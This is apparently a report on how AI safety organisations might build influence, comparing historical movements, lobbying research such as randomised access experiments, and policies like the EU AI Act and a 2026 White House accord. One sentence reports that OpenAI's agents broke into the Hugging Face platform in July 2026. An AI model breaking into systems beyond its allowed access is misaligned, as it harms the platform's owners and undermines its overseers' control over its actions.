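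Muehlhauser noticed that both groups appealed to the general public before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists in the nearest established field. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, whose account may well be biased, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their society's rules to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. AI safety organisations depend on the good opinion of AI researchers, so they could reasonably take this as a warning.

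Muehlhauser cautions, however, that the slow growth of the two fields may be entirely due to doubts about whether the technologies are possible. One of his successes is also a counterexample. The condensed *Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience in 1945, before Hayek had founded the Mont Pelerin Society, and free-market economists still became respectable. The two failures provide some evidence, but they are too few to distinguish a cause of failure from a coincidence.

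He mainly concludes that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and student clubs, have precedents and "often work". He also finds that fields differ greatly in who pays for them, how actively the funders direct the work, and how much of their growth comes from events outside anyone's control. He chose his cases mostly from fields that grew, so "often" is not an estimate of how likely these methods are to work.

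No one appears to have estimated a base rate, meaning the share of all comparable groups that achieve their aims. A researcher would have to list every group with a similar aim and method founded in some period, including those that left hardly any records. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, then count the groups that succeeded. The think tanks that Antony Fisher helped start after the Institute of Economic Affairs are a possible sample, since most are far less famous than the institute. A funder would learn more from even a crude count than from another study of Pugwash.

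### How long victories took

The cases give a rough idea of how long success takes when it comes. The third column of the table shows the time from each group's founding to one well-known victory. The other columns use an earlier and a later victory where there is a plausible one.

| Group and founding year | Earlier victory | Chosen victory | Later victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1957 | 6 years (test ban, 1963) | 6 years (test ban, 1963) | 15 years (missile defence treaty, 1972) |
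| Abolition committee, 1787 | 1 year (limits on crowding in slave ships, 1788) | 20 years (end of the slave trade, 1807) | 46 years (act to end slavery, 1833) |
| Fabian Society, 1884 | 18 years (Education Act, 1902) | 24 years (old-age pensions, 1908) | 34 years (Labour's constitution, 1918) |
| Mont Pelerin Society, 1947 | 24 years (end of the dollar's link to gold, 1971) | 32 years (Thatcher's election, 1979) | 34 years (Reagan's presidency, 1981) |
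| Federalist Society, 1982 | 24 years (Samuel Alito joins the Supreme Court, 2006) | 40 years (end of the constitutional right to abortion, 2022) | 42 years (courts stop deferring to agencies' readings of law, 2024) |
| **Median** | **18 years** | **24 years** | **34 years** |

The median of 24 years therefore depends partly on which victories one picks. Using it also assumes that the groups caused these events, which is doubtful for old-age pensions and the test ban. The median excludes groups that have not yet reached their goals. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology have not reached theirs after about 60 and 40 years, and adding them to the chosen victories would raise the median to 32 years.

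Forecasts for advanced AI vary even more. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 as the forecast date for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with an outstanding record. Both medians use a demanding definition and assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

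If we count from 2023, when some AI safety organisations began public campaigning, they would have five to nine years on the Metaculus dates. Only Pugwash won anything that quickly by the table's main measure. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dates they would have 24 to 27 years, which was enough for Pugwash, the abolitionists and, barely, the Fabians. A plan to train students who will run ministries in 2050 depends on the later dates being right.

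AI safety could move faster than the older movements. Its organizing began well before the public campaigns of 2023, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups, dates from 2000. California adopted SB 53 only two years after those campaigns began. AI also changes fast enough to create frequent openings for new laws, whereas Hayek had to wait a generation for an economic crisis. But SB 53 is the equivalent of the 1788 limits on crowding on slave ships, a useful regulation that falls well short of what many campaigners want. Their larger demands, such as an international prohibition on superintelligence, look more like the abolition of slavery.

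### What the older strategies depended on

The historical groups could persuade people slowly because they had time, patrons who stayed with them, parties willing to listen, opponents they could bypass, and the chance to recover from mistakes.

Money is the easiest of these to find in AI safety. Public First alone spent more on the 2026 midterms than Pugwash's American branch would have spent in a century at its 1960s rate. But the money comes from few donors, and AI developers are among them. Pugwash's experience with Eaton suggests that a group may have to choose between a generous patron and a reputation for neutrality. Muehlhauser points out that the environmental and animal movements grew mostly on small gifts from many people, even when the cause brought donors no material benefit. PauseAI could in principle grow that way, but its British branch had not done so by mid-2026.

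It is harder to judge whether advocacy groups need a sympathetic party. Abolition passed under ministers who already favoured it, and the Federalist Society needed Republican presidents. AI safety has no party of its own, which helps in one respect, because Public First can support both Democrats and Republicans, and ControlAI's British supporters can sign its statement without abandoning their parties. But it may also mean that no party makes AI safety a priority, and one minister willing to find time for a bill is worth more than the signatures of over a hundred parliamentarians.

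The rise of bioethics, a case that effective altruists discuss less often, met the weakest opposition. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, and in a 1972 survey none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in it. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject, and Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the new field up to the end of the 1970s. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required such a course, and bioethicists had influenced important early laws and court decisions. Some areas of AI policy are still similarly neglected, especially technical questions that few officials or companies have worked on. But on the main question of whether to restrain developers, AI safety organisations face some of the richest companies in the world. The developers do disagree among themselves, and the abolitionists showed that a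 campaign can beat an entrenched industry, though they needed a mass movement and 20 years to do it.

Earlier movements also had time to recover from their mistakes. The Fabians lost their Liberal allies in 1893 and had 25 years to find new ones before Labour adopted its constitution. The conservative funders wasted most of a decade on badly designed law firms. Many mistakes in AI policy can be reversed too. A legislature can amend a clumsy reporting rule, and harm from AI may build up slowly enough for governments to respond. But if the worst fears of AI safety organisations are correct, a government that acts too late on loss of control won't get a second chance. Pugwash is the closest precedent, because a nuclear war would have been just as irreversible. Its scientists could point to Hiroshima and to fallout that anyone with the right instruments could measure, whereas the 2026 incidents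 that AI safety organisations can cite have so far done far less damage.

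## Statistical studies and field experiments on money and access

Histories of successful movements leave out most of the groups that failed. Political scientists can avoid this problem by choosing a sample of policy disputes before they know who won, then recording each side's resources and what it achieved. They can also run field experiments, in which a real organisation randomly varies how it approaches officials. Most of this research comes from the United States, where lobbyists have to register and report their income. Most of it also predates the current fights over AI, so it can only suggest how money and access work in AI policy.

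### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in the US federal government over four years. They interviewed more than 300 advocates and collected information on over 2,000 who had played a significant part. For each issue, they grouped advocates who wanted the same outcome into sides, added up each side's resources and checked which side got more of what it wanted.

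About 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. The simple contest model, where a side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, predicts a much closer relationship between resources and success.

The researchers' explanation is that lobbyists rarely act alone. Organisations differ greatly in wealth, but a rich company often has poorer groups on its side and another rich company against it, and officials respond to each side as a whole. The safety groups that opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws probably benefited from their allies in this way.

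A small group can win often without having much influence. Suppose two companies spend 100 units each on opposite sides of a bill, and a charity adds 1 unit to one side. Under the contest formula, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, the charity has almost no effect, raising its side's chance from 50 per cent to 101/201, or 50.2 per cent. Yet over many such fights, it would win about as often as a company that spent a hundred times as much, and a researcher who compared the two would conclude that money made no difference.

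If advocates spend most on the fights they expect to be hardest, money will also look less useful than it is. The rich may have won many of their victories before the study began. A company that likes current law only has to stop other people's campaigns to change it, so it may benefit when most of them fail.

Even so, the study is better evidence than any collection of famous fights. Leech, one of the original team, later revisited the data. Leech and Pfaff describe the study as the largest of its kind and the only one to select its issues at random. A review from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, highlights the study's finding that policy had changed on significantly more of the issues by the end of the four years than earlier. The reviewer concludes that even the cleverest lobbyists can't predict which issue will move next, and that the groups that gain are those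 still there when one does. Kingdon's theory of policy windows implies much the same.

### Whose preferences does policy follow?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked whether policy follows the views of average citizens, economic elites, business groups or groups with a mass membership. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, they used 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002. For each issue, they had survey data on what people of different incomes wanted, the positions of major interest groups, and a record of whether the government adopted the change. They estimated how well each group's preferences predicted the outcome, holding the others' preferences constant.

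Business groups and economic elites had a substantial independent effect on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had "little or no independent influence". If this is right, it is discouraging for AI safety organisations that plan to win by changing public opinion, particularly PauseAI, which hopes to become a mass movement.

The result is famous but disputed, including in a published rebuttal by Bashir (2015). Rich and average Americans want the same thing most of the time, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. If the two groups agree on about 90 of 100 proposals, only the other ten can show whose opinion mattered. If the rich got their way on six of those ten and average citizens on four, the rich would appear to have more influence, but two issues going the other way would reverse the finding. Surveys also measure opinion with some error, and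 when the two groups' opinions overlap this much, small errors can shift a lot of the apparent influence from one group to the other.

The word "independent" also matters, since average citizens may often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. That is a worrying form of democracy, but it may make little difference to a campaign with broad support across income groups. A safety rule that both rich and poor voters like would be one of the 90 proposals.

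Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) asks how this result can be consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues, where lobbying resources barely mattered. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the resources of opposing sides in each dispute, while Gilens and Page looked at the positions of a few dozen leading groups and industries across many disputes. A leading industry might usually win because it employs people in every congressional district, whatever it spends on lobbyists. Its influence would then show up in Gilens and Page's study but not in Baumgartner's. If so, AI safety organisations that matched the developers' lobbying budgets still wouldn't have the developers' influence.

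### What a connection to a senator is worth

Lobbyists who used to work for politicians earn more than other lobbyists, but perhaps only because they are more able or know more about how Congress works. To separate connections from ability, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied what happened to former Senate aides when the senator they had worked for left office. The senator's departure removes most of the connection's value without changing the lobbyist's skills.

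"Revolving Door Lobbyists" combined lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with employment records and identified 88 lobbyists whose former boss in the Senate left office during that period. It compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure, using other former aides from the same party and chamber to account for changes in the market. Revenue fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former aide. It had not been falling beforehand, dropped within six months of the senator's departure, and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later.

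The size of the fall depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists connected to a senator on the Finance Committee lost 36 per cent, and those connected to one on the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending, lost 31 per cent. Lobbyists whose senator sat on neither committee had no detectable loss. Losing a connection in the House of Representatives had no clear effect on average, but losing a connection to a member of its tax-writing committee did.

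Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results favour theories in which connections matter over those in which lobbyists supply only expertise, such as Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidies. That may go a little too far, because a lobbyist who drafts amendments for a senator also needs an office that trusts her work, and a former aide would know exactly what that office needs. When the senator leaves, the lobbyist loses the person who used her expertise.

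The study is good evidence that clients pay for access. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that clients get anything for their money. Clients might be buying a better law, early warning of a bad one, or just reassurance. The finding suggests that a small group should not build its whole strategy on one friendly politician, since that friendship can lose its value at the next election.

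### Do donors get better meetings?

Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran the first randomised experiment on whether political donations buy access, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, which was asking House representatives to add their names as supporters, or co-sponsors, of a bill to ban a chemical. The experiment covered 191 representatives of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill.

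In each district, CREDO Action found about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting, then emailed the representative's office. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three whose politicians were similar. In each group, one randomly chosen office received an email that described the visitors as local campaign donors, and the other two received one that described them as local constituents. The emails were otherwise identical, and neither described the visitors as donors to that representative.

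Of the 64 offices that expected donors, eight (12.5 per cent) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three (2.4 per cent) of the 127 that expected constituents. Including the next most senior aides raises the figures to 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. Differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The likelihood of getting any meeting rose much less, from 43.3 to 48.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the word "donors" mainly affected who came to the meeting. A group without donors could still get a meeting, but usually with a junior member of staff.

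These results are based on small numbers from one organisation and one party in the summer of 2013. The researchers also note that staff may have taken the label as a sign that the organisation cared more about the bill. On the other hand, the test was mild because it changed only a few words in an email, whereas large donors often hand over a cheque in person and get to know the politician.

ControlAI's briefings with British lawmakers suggest that a group can sometimes meet with politicians, not just their staff, without donating. But an MP has far fewer constituents and staff than a member of Congress, so ControlAI's success in London may be weak evidence of what a similar group could do in Washington.

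### Can a lobbyist's information change a legislator's position?

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether lobbyists who get access to legislators also win their support. The study involved three real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills, and the researchers recorded how many then publicly supported the bills.

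| Lobbyist and method | Measure of support | Without the lobbyist's information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College's own lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| President of a colleges' association, by email | Tweeting support | 0.0% | 0.0% |

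The information did not increase support in any of the four experiments. After statistical adjustments, the estimated effects were −1.2, −1.4, −0.9 and 0.0 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero.

Three of these experiments are weaker than they look because they measured support by tweets, and hardly anyone tweeted. In the first email experiment, the percentages represent six tweets without the information and three with it. In the last, none of the 196 legislators tweeted, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the email changed anyone's mind. The colleges' lobbyist considered tweets a real help in building a coalition, but most lobbying has other aims.

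The experiment with the veterans' advocate is more informative. The advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. He briefed them on a random selection from 16 bills that would help veterans. The best estimate is that he slightly reduced support, but the data are also consistent with an increase of up to about three points.

A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same kind of briefing to other legislators. Camp and colleagues report that these briefings worked and suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan aide more than an advocate. However, the raw difference of about ten percentage points is partly due to chance, because the aide happened to brief legislators on two bills that were already popular. After adjustment, the difference shrinks to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could also be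 zero. An earlier experiment with the same aide did find a clear effect, which makes Camp and colleagues' interpretation plausible, but the comparison with the advocate isn't enough to confirm it.

Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to back its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying legislative staff over dinner increased their legislators' public support for a budget item, while lobbying the staff inside the capitol did not. The dinner result supports the common belief that relationships matter.

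These results are consistent with Hall and Deardorff, who expect lobbying to help legislators who already agree. An experiment that briefs both supporters and opponents will average that help across both groups, including people who don't want it. These bills were also largely finished, and Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more effect earlier, when they can help draft a bill or persuade a committee to take it up. None of the four experiments would cover the Secure AI Project's work as official sponsor of SB 53.

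Some information does seem to change votes. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's plans for spending, and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The results were useful because politicians care about their voters' opinions and rarely have good data on them for a particular bill. Legislators could also use the results without trusting a stranger's view of what the law should be.

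A 2014 reanalysis of this experiment concluded that legislators had passed the information on to colleagues with similar views, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock corrected his reanalysis in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding that his code had mistakenly treated all the legislators as equally close to one another in their politics. With the error fixed, there was not enough evidence that the information spread at all. Advocacy groups therefore can't cite this experiment as evidence that briefing a few legislators will spread their message through the chamber.

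The most encouraging results for research organisations come from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs when they saw them, giving more weight to larger studies. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that a municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

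That is a change in actual policy, which none of the American experiments on lobbying achieved. But tax reminders are close to an ideal case because they are cheap and bring in money, a mayor can usually introduce them without a long legislative fight, and no rich industry opposes them. Most proposals from AI safety organisations would impose costs on powerful companies and need the agreement of many people. The nearest equivalent in AI policy might be advice on how a government department should test an AI system before buying it, because the official who reads the research can also act on it.

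### Why access may not bring influence

A meeting can change a policy only if the official is open to persuasion and able to act, and if the group's opponents don't undo the effect in the next meeting. Officials may also meet with a group because they already agree with it, in which case the meeting reflects their support more than it causes it.

Even when access helps, its effect on policy can be too small to detect. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, calling the visitors donors raised the chance of a meeting with a senior official by about 13 percentage points. If each such meeting made the representative 10 points more likely to co-sponsor the bill, which is a generous assumption, the label would raise co-sponsorship by only 1.3 points, or less than one extra co-sponsor among the 64 offices. Nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two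 groups, including several whose offices had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman rightly say this is weak evidence either way.

A legislator hears from lobbyists, party leaders, donors, journalists and constituents, often about the same bill. Camp and colleagues point out that these influences can't all have large, consistent and independent effects, so legislators must ignore most of the appeals they receive. An advocacy group should therefore expect the average meeting to achieve very little, though a few might matter a great deal, such as one with a committee chair who is looking for a bill to introduce.

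The New Mexico experiment shows that influence doesn't always require the kind of access that lobbyists sell. The legislators there responded to a fact they lacked and wanted. This may explain why former aides command such high fees even though lobbyists' briefings have so little effect in experiments. The aides know what a particular office wants, while the experiments gave everyone the same information.

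### Visible and obscure issues

Competition for officials' attention varies enormously between issues. Baumgartner and Leech (2001) used more than 19,000 lobbying reports to count the groups that had worked on each of 137 randomly chosen issues. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, but eight issues involved more than 300 each. The busiest 5 per cent of issues (about seven) accounted for over 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quieter half for less than 3 per cent.

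Money probably matters more on issues that get little public attention. Voters are unlikely to punish a politician over a clause they have never heard of, and journalists are unlikely to tell them about it. An official may hear from only one side and have no independent way to check what it says. On a well-known issue, politicians already have a public position, their party cares how they vote, and another lobbyist is just one among hundreds. Extra spending there is also more likely to prompt an opponent to spend more.

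There is only moderate evidence that lobbying works better on issues the public doesn't notice. *Informational Lobbying*, an online review of the research that puts a probability on each of its conclusions, gives this claim 65 per cent. Its author considers the evidence in this field much worse than in other areas. The review gives 70 per cent to the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it.

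Some findings suggest otherwise. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws and found that legislators were no more likely to vote with their district's opinion when media attention was high or when their district was competitive. Both should have mattered if visibility made politicians follow voters more closely. Ideology predicted their votes much better. Gilens and Page also found strong business influence on issues that pollsters had thought worth asking the public about, so those issues can't have been completely obscure.

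Perhaps attention weakens lobbyists without giving voters much more power, because legislators fall back on their own beliefs. If so, publicity would help an AI safety organisation mainly when most legislators already sympathise with its cause.

One advantage of obscure issues for a small expert group is that it might be one of 15 organisations involved instead of one of 300. In AI policy, such issues would include the definition of a serious incident, or the technical standard a company must meet to show that it has complied with a law. But a developer can send three engineers to every meeting about such a standard, and nobody outside will notice if it gets its way. A group may win a public fight over a bill and then lose much of what it won when the details are worked out, because it can't afford to keep sending someone to the meetings.

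### The money gap in AI

Federal lobbying reports give a rough idea of what developers can spend. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024. Anthropic reported $720,000 for 2024 and Meta $24.4 million. Meta's total is about as much as 24 American charities could spend together if each spent the $1 million maximum under the IRS's numerical test. In the 2000s, a connection to one senator was worth $182,000 a year to a former aide, which is more than PauseAI UK's entire budget.

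The number of lobbyists has also grown. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. Most worked for companies or trade associations. Many of these clients were businesses that use AI and have no view on catastrophic risk, so not all of the lobbyists opposed safety groups, but they all competed for the same officials' time.

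These figures are a poor guide to either side's total effort. Meta also lobbies about privacy, children's safety and tax, so only part of its $24.4 million concerns AI. Much of what AI safety organisations do never appears in the reports. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues explain that US law defines a lobbyist as someone who spends at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. A researcher who mostly writes papers and meets a few congressional aides therefore doesn't count.

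Philanthropy makes the gap look narrower. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, more than 50 times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has for years funded research, training and policy work on AI risk. Some of that research is technical, so its total giving on AI overstates what it spends on influencing governments. A fair comparison would also have to include spending on elections, which both sides now fund.

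The study of 98 issues suggests that this gap matters less than it seems to, because resources did little to predict who won. That is only partly reassuring, because the disputes it covered often had wealth on both sides, and in AI policy the largest companies sometimes all oppose the same bill. When they do, allies outside the industry help a safety group more than a larger budget would. Developers also have the money to work on every obscure question at once, while a group with two policy staff has to pick.

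### Dependence on a few donors

A small number of people fund the safety side. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have been Open Philanthropy's main funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor to work on AI risk. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic itself now gives money directly. Some of the most important supporters of stricter AI rules have therefore had a financial interest in a company those rules would regulate.

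Olson's theory predicts this concentration of funding, which also has practical advantages. A group with one committed funder can start work quickly and doesn't have to alarm the public to attract small donations. The conservative legal movement did well with support from a few foundations that were willing to wait for results.

Advocacy groups can lose money when a funder changes its mind. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied for strict regulation, closed in 2025 after it ran short of money. If ten organisations depend on the same foundation, one decision there can weaken all ten in the same year. These organisations may also be less independent than they appear. An official who hears the same proposal from five think tanks might assume that five groups of experts agree, even though a single funder chose all five partly because they think alike.

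It is harder to tell whether donors change what groups say. A funder with a stake in a developer can have an effect without giving instructions, by supporting groups whose views it finds reasonable. Groups that want a total halt to AI development will then find it harder to grow. Staff may also avoid criticising a possible donor. But donors who made their money in AI, or invested in it, could still sincerely want regulation, and the groups they support mostly held their views before they received the money. Studies of campaign contributions face the same problem, because donors give to people who already agree with them.

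A sceptic could test a group's independence by looking for cases where its donor's interests conflict with its cause. If a group with money from Anthropic's investors criticised Anthropic by name, or backed a rule that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors, that would be some evidence of independence. Support for a rule that Anthropic already follows and its rivals don't would prove very little, since a sincere safety group and an industry front would both support it.

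A funder's money can damage a group's credibility even if it doesn't change the group's views. Opponents can present a safety rule as one company's attempt to burden its competitors, and people who distrust the whole industry can make the same accusation. An AI safety organisation facing the choice Pugwash faced over Cyrus Eaton's money could limit the share of its budget that comes from any one source, or refuse gifts from developers and their investors. Either policy would leave most small groups with less money and might force them to close.

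Voluntarily publishing the names of donors has a much smaller downside. It gives critics some material to use against the group, but officials and journalists are likely to find out about a large donor anyway, and it is better for the group to tell them first.

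## AI safety groups' work inside governments

Some AI safety organisations and their funders tried to influence governments long before the public campaigns of 2023. They funded research institutes and trained people for government jobs, so when ChatGPT made AI a political subject, some of those people already worked in or near the offices that had to respond. Four policies illustrate what this work achieved: Britain's AI Safety Institute, President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

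### Expert letters and official replies

The most visible attempts to influence officials were open letters, although their authors usually addressed companies and the public as well.

| Date and statement | Some of the signatories | Demand | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No government imposed a pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament said they shared some of the concerns and asked for an international summit |
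| May 2023, *Statement on AI Risk* | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Britain's prime minister said his government was looking at it very carefully. The president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech |
| September 2025, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates | Agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do | That week an American official told the UN Security Council that his country rejected centralised global control of AI |
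| October 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence* | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No national ban followed |

Officials responded most warmly to the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which required the least of them. It was one sentence long and proposed no policy, which is probably why company heads could sign it. It gave politicians a respectable reason to discuss extinction, but they could agree with all of it without taking any action.

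By 2026 some AI companies were asking for restraint themselves. The public statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, says the leading developers spent that month demanding binding federal oversight. They got a voluntary accord instead. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, warned that companies might use safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

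### Britain's AI Safety Institute

In March 2023 the British government proposed light regulation of AI and said little about catastrophic risk. The next month it announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

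Safety organisations' documented contributions are mostly people and methods. ARC Evals (now METR), an American nonprofit that tests whether models can do dangerous things, was an early partner of the taskforce. In 2023, few people outside such groups and the AI companies knew how to run these tests, so the institute would probably have worked differently without the groups' help.

There is less evidence that they caused the government to set it up. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave the claim only one sentence and no example. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology, and the companies were telling him about the same dangers.

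Political interest in AI safety then fell. Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the Paris summit in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and that the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Days later the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyber-attacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which the previous government created, still tests advanced models.

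### Biden's executive order

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 (2023) required developers of large models to share their safety tests with the government and directed agencies to set testing standards, according to the legal site Lawfare. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

RAND, a large American think tank, helped to write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 to study risks from AI and biology. That April, a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, was circulating a plan to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.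 RAND told Politico that he did so because the plan was unfinished. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, and Biden signed the order six weeks later.

Both sides agree that RAND contributed, but they disagree about how much. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case for a large role in a 2024 letter to RAND. He wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's involvement days before the order was signed, and that a spokesperson later described it as only initial recommendations for some provisions. He also cited a second Politico report, which said that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. According to Cruz, all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony appear in the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s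 Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's reply that its purpose is to do research and share it.

Cruz wanted to embarrass RAND and Biden, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies in his letter. RAND had a reason to play down its role, because governments value its independence. Even so, handing over draft text is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a report and a policy. But it doesn't show that the order would have lacked these provisions without that text. Leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and a federal agency had published a framework for managing AI risk, so officials could have found some of the same ideas there.

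Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after it was issued. In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes against them, RAND researchers had noted that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. The testing institute that the Commerce Department set up to help carry out the order survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

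### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated systems according to their intended use, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model has no particular intended use, so its developer would have had few duties. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter, urged the EU to close this gap, and national governments were discussing it by the end of that year.

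ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so it can't have put the subject on the agenda by itself. But academics had noticed the same gap as the institute, and companies that build products on other firms' models had a commercial reason to want those firms to share the legal burden.

Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the December deal kept them. It set stricter rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which are presumed to pose systemic risks. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, considers Parliament's role decisive.

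Safety researchers had their clearest role after the deal. The Act left many details to a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio, who had signed both 2023 letters, chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Their specific roles are publicly documented, though the chairs had to take account of comments from companies, governments and other groups.

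The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to follow a year later. CeSIA notes that the Act excludes military uses, and believes it also excludes models that a company uses only internally. It thinks the Act's effect elsewhere depends on how well the Commission's AI Office does its job and whether commissioners will impose fines during a geopolitical crisis.

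### The White House accord

No safety organisation has a documented role in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, relied on an unnamed source to trace the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays Gold's report, Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the main companies could agree on, and shared a draft with other executives, whom Huang helped to recruit.

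Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports. The single page sets out four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
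- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports

AI Central objects that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the text uses "should" throughout and contains no penalties. Trump called the text "morally binding".

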